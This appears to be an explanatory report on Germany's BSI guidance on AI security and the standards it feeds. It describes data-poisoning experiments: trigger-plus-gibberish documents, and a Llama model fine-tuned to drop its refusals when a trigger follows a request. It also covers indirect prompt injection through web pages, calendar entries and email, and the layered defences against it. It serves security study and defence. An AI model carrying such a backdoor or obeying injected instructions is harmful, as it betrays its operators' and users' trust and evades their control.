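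*Regularisation* covers ways to stop a model from relying too heavily on peculiarities of its training data. BSI's 2022 study suggests randomly changing the training pictures, which can destroy a trigger. Random cropping, for example, will sometimes cut off a Y in the corner, but it does nothing against a faint pattern that covers the whole picture.

According to BSI, many defences assume a trigger of a particular size or shape, or a particular number of affected classes, and it is often unclear whether they work otherwise. Researchers have not tested many of them against adaptive attacks, and BSI warns that this can create "a false sense of security". BSI suggests combining defences that work on different principles, because a change that hides an attack from one may expose it to another.

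### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

BSI warns that a few poisoned samples may be enough to corrupt training. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of this in the early training of language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

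Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, which is very high for gibberish. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success.

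The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

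The result supports BSI's warning and makes it more worrying for large models, because the attacker's work stays the same while the amount of text to check grows. But it does not establish 250 as a general threshold. An image classifier may need more or fewer, and 250 would be 6% of the mole classifier's 4,000 photographs. The backdoor was also simple, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that getting documents into the training data is usually the harder part for an attacker.

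Souly and colleagues tested two other backdoors but did not establish a similar minimum for them. One, which made a model switch from English to German, weakened slowly when they continued training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. They did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a language model into a helpful and harmless assistant.

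The other backdoor experiment more closely resembles the work of developers who adapt someone else's model. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a published language model, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A developer who suspects that a contractor has poisoned her data therefore cannot rely on adding clean data, and needs to find and remove the poisoned samples.

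## BSI's other AI security publications and the standards they feed

BSI published longer studies of AI security before the guide and has since published more specialised papers, mostly about language models. The guide leaves out most of the technical detail that developers may want and sets no pass-or-fail requirements for auditors, so both may need other documents.

### The longer studies

In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) examined what can go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from planning and data collection to training, evaluation and operation. They use "connectionist" for neural networks and other systems that learn from examples, in contrast to *symbolic* AI, such as an expert system whose rules a person has written.

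Many of the dangers the paper lists don't involve adversarial images. The people who label the training pictures may be unreliable, so the developer should check random samples of their work. As many as 30% of the labels in an existing data set can be wrong even if nobody has attacked it. The software libraries used to build models may also contain bugs or backdoors. The paper also suggests splitting a task into smaller ones, since a person can interpret and monitor a small module more easily than one network that does everything. The developer of the mole classifier could have used one model to cut out the mole and another to judge it. This would probably have removed most of the rulers, even if she never learned that they were a problem.

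The paper concludes that developers have to combine several protective measures, on different levels, to reach even "a minimum level of IT security". Using different levels helps because the measures are then less likely to fail on the same attacks. Suppose three defences each stop 80% of attacks. If they failed independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of attacks would get past all three. But three ways of hardening the same classifier are likely to fail on the same images, and then the figure could be close to 20%. A query limit, a hardened classifier and a doctor who looks at doubtful cases fail for different reasons, so together they should come closer to 0.8%.

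The 2020 paper is mainly about integrity, which means protecting the data and the model from tampering, and largely leaves out confidentiality. A later BSI project, *Security of AI-Systems: Fundamentals*, covers stolen models and leaked training data. It produced three studies. *Adversarial Deep Learning*, which BSI dates to 15 August 2022, is the closest to the guide and adds best-practice guidelines for certifying and verifying neural networks. *Provision or Use of External Data or Trained Models* covers data and models that developers take over from others. *Security Considerations for Symbolic and Hybrid AI* goes beyond machine learning, the guide's only subject, and is the best starting point for developers whose products combine a neural network with hand-written rules.

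### Requirements an auditor can check

A developer can follow the guide's advice to weigh a defence against its drawbacks and still decide to do nothing. Advice like this is acceptable in a guide but useless in an audit, because two auditors could examine the same system and disagree about whether it complied. An auditor needs a definite criterion, such as the pass mark in the traffic sign audit.

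In 2019 BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work on such criteria and the tools for applying them. An early result was the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), which BSI describes as an initial basis for professional users to assess the security of cloud AI services. It therefore serves customers as well as developers. A clinic that sends photographs to the mole classifier cannot inspect the firm's training data, but it can ask for an auditor's report against AIC4. BSI says it revises the criteria regularly, so the clinic should also ask which edition the auditor used and whether that edition fits the 2026 edition of C5, BSI's general criteria for cloud services.

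It is less clear how to audit AI in cars or medical devices. BSI holds a yearly workshop on the question with the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. Two white papers called *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, from 2021 and 2022, summarise the results. The 2022 paper contains a "certification readiness matrix", with the stages of a system's life cycle on one side and technical aspects such as robustness and explainability on the other. A cell might record how well auditors can currently assess robustness during operation. The answer changes with research and depends on the use, such as recognising traffic signs or examining skin moles, so the paper's method is to compare several matrices.

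In his 2023 presentation, von Twickel said that the methods and tools for auditing AI systems "either do not exist yet or are not yet sufficiently applicable in practice". He proposed a modular catalogue of requirements. BSI would develop guidelines for fields such as mobility, healthcare, finance and biometrics, use them to improve a general model, and bring the results to standards committees.

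### Language models and prompt injection

BSI released the first version of *Generative AI Models* on 15 May 2023, a month after the guide. It wrote the paper for companies and public authorities that are considering using such models, and most of them will never train one. Version 1.1 (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024) gathered the countermeasures for language models into one chapter, because a single measure often helps against several risks, and added a cross-reference table. The current version also covers image and video generators, and BSI intends to add other kinds, such as audio generators.

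Language models are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, an attack with no close equivalent in image classifiers. A language model receives one long stretch of text, which may contain the operator's instructions, the user's question and a web page that the software has fetched. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from material it should only read, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't need access to the model. She leaves the text in a document or on a website and waits for the model to process it.

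Programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms. They solved it by sending the commands and the user's entries to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel that works as dependably. Training a model to prioritize the operator's instructions makes it more likely to do so, but doesn't guarantee it.

Prompt injection requires no gradients and little technical skill. The damage it does depends mostly on what the surrounding software allows the model to do. If an assistant can only summarise email, the attacker can only falsify a summary, but if it can also search files and send messages, the attacker may get the files. The Decoder mentions that Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and that hidden instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research.

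BSI and its French counterpart ANSSI responded in 2025 with joint design principles based on *zero trust*, the idea from network security that no user or component gets access merely for being inside the system already. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) summarises the agencies' recommendations as limiting the system's access rights, making its decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. Limiting access rights is probably the most dependable measure, because it still works after an injection has succeeded. Supervision depends on the supervisor's attention, which will soon lapse if they have to approve 200 actions a day.

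In November 2025 BSI followed with *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, quotes BSI's announcement, which gives the audience as developers and IT managers in companies and authorities that operate a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT. The main technical measures are:

- carefully written system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model
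- filters for malicious content
- a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the model's actions can affect
- retrieval of documents from trusted sources only
- explicit confirmation by the user before the system carries out an action.

BSI adds organisational measures, such as staff training and adversarial testing, along with worked use cases and a checklist. According to the vendor blog ayedo, the suggested baseline includes structured prompts and minimal privileges for the model's actions.

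BSI warns that "there is no single bullet proof solution" and, as in 2020, recommends several layers of defence. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), BSI compiled the measures from public sources and checked that each already exists in available tools or software libraries. This makes the checklist practical, but a filter can be available for years before anyone tests it against an adaptive attacker. BSI also tells readers to do their own research beyond the paper, because it expects the attacks to change as quickly as the models.

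### From guidance to standards

BSI's guidance is voluntary. Standards usually are too, although a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract. Unlike the guidance, a standard is agreed by a committee, normally after a public consultation. In the EU, a *harmonised standard* also has a legal effect. Once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company complying with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements.

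BSI took part in work on the German Standardization Roadmap on AI, in which the standards institute DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart DKE identified gaps in standards. The first edition, from 2020, called for a basic AI security standard for all industries that would combine existing IT security standards and tests with AI-specific additions. This is similar to the guide's advice to begin with ordinary security. Von Twickel also lists BSI's participation in the international body ISO, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and a group on securing AI at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute.

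ETSI adopted the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models and data. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

The standard often uses "shall" where the guide advises. Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes, a form of checksum, for any model components they release to others. If they offer outsiders an interface to the model, they shall apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on the number of queries. They shall also document where public training data came from, and should record at least the address of each scraped page and the time they obtained it, so that they can check whether they used a page later reported as poisoned.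 Some requirements are still vague. Developers shall ensure that systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, but that provision contains no attack budget or pass mark, so an auditor would have to find them elsewhere. ETSI has a separate document on assessing conformity.

The ETSI standard lists the BSI guide among its references and cites it under the principles on secure design, human responsibility and the protection of assets. Under the principle on evaluating threats, it cites the NIST taxonomy instead. These references are background reading, and nobody has to follow them to conform to the standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to British and American guidelines and a British code of practice. The citations therefore don't show that any requirement came from the guide.

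ISO and its electrotechnical partner IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, after starting work on it in 2022. ISO/IEC (2026) say it covers security threats specific to AI systems and is for organisations of any size that develop or use them. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* counts at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. Of the new standards, it is the closest to the BSI guide in both form and content, since it offers explanations and advice instead of requirements. ISO27001security criticises it for largely disregarding accidents and insiders.

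### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns part of this subject into law. Article 15(5) requires *high-risk* AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem. Four of them correspond to attacks in the guide:

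| The guide | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|
| Evasion attacks | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Information extraction attacks | Confidentiality attacks |
| Poisoning and backdoors through training data | Data poisoning |
| Poisoning and backdoors through a pre-trained model | Model poisoning |
| No separate family | Model flaws |

The guide and the Act overlap a lot, but following the guide is not enough to comply with the Act. The Act also requires developers to respond to attacks and repair the damage, while the guide is mostly about preventing and detecting attacks. The Act prescribes no particular defence, so how much a developer has to do depends on the circumstances and the risks.

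CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard, prEN 18282, whose stated aim is to support Article 15(5). The draft dates from May 2026. It has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. A further clause covers generative models. The chapter on testing covers acceptance criteria and what testers should assume the attacker knows, two things an auditor needs that the BSI guide does not provide.

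DIN lists the document as a draft and kept its public enquiry open until 15 July 2026. The next step could be quick, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards, under which a positive enquiry can make the usual formal vote unnecessary. CEN and CENELEC would then address comments from the enquiry in the following version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The published standard would create a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had cited it.

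The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The mole classifier would probably belong to this second group, as a medical device. The Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle approval law, so Article 15 would not apply directly to a traffic sign assistant. This makes BSI's work with the United Nations on vehicle rules more important.

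### BSI's position in late 2026

By the end of 2026, BSI was worried above all about attackers who use AI, a subject the guide does not cover. BSI had earlier reported that language models lower the barriers to malicious activity, for example by helping with malware and deceptive messages. In its annual report of 19 November, *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), BSI said that AI agents now find vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and chain several together into new attacks. BSI raised its assessment of the situation in Germany from "tense" to "tense to critical".

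The report covers July 2025 to June 2026. Compared with the previous period, scans for vulnerable systems rose by 57% and attacks exploiting vulnerabilities by 48%, while the number of new malware variants sent by email fell by 20%. A new overall index, with 2024 set at 100, averaged 170 points. The index is a rough guide at best, since it combines attack surfaces, attacks and their effects in one number, and BSI says that sharply higher ransom payments in individual cases noticeably influenced it.

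These figures are relevant to the guide's advice about ordinary security, although they do not measure attacks on machine-learning models. BSI names AI, along with internet-connected devices, as a main reason the vulnerable attack surface grew by 117%. It also complains that organisations are introducing even basic protective measures slowly or not at all.

A month earlier, on 22 October 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, had criticised leading AI providers for being lax about cybersecurity and said their voluntary commitments were not enough. She called for technical regulation to settle who owns an AI system, what its task is and what it has the authority to do. BSI and ANSSI had already recommended, but not required, that operators limit that authority.
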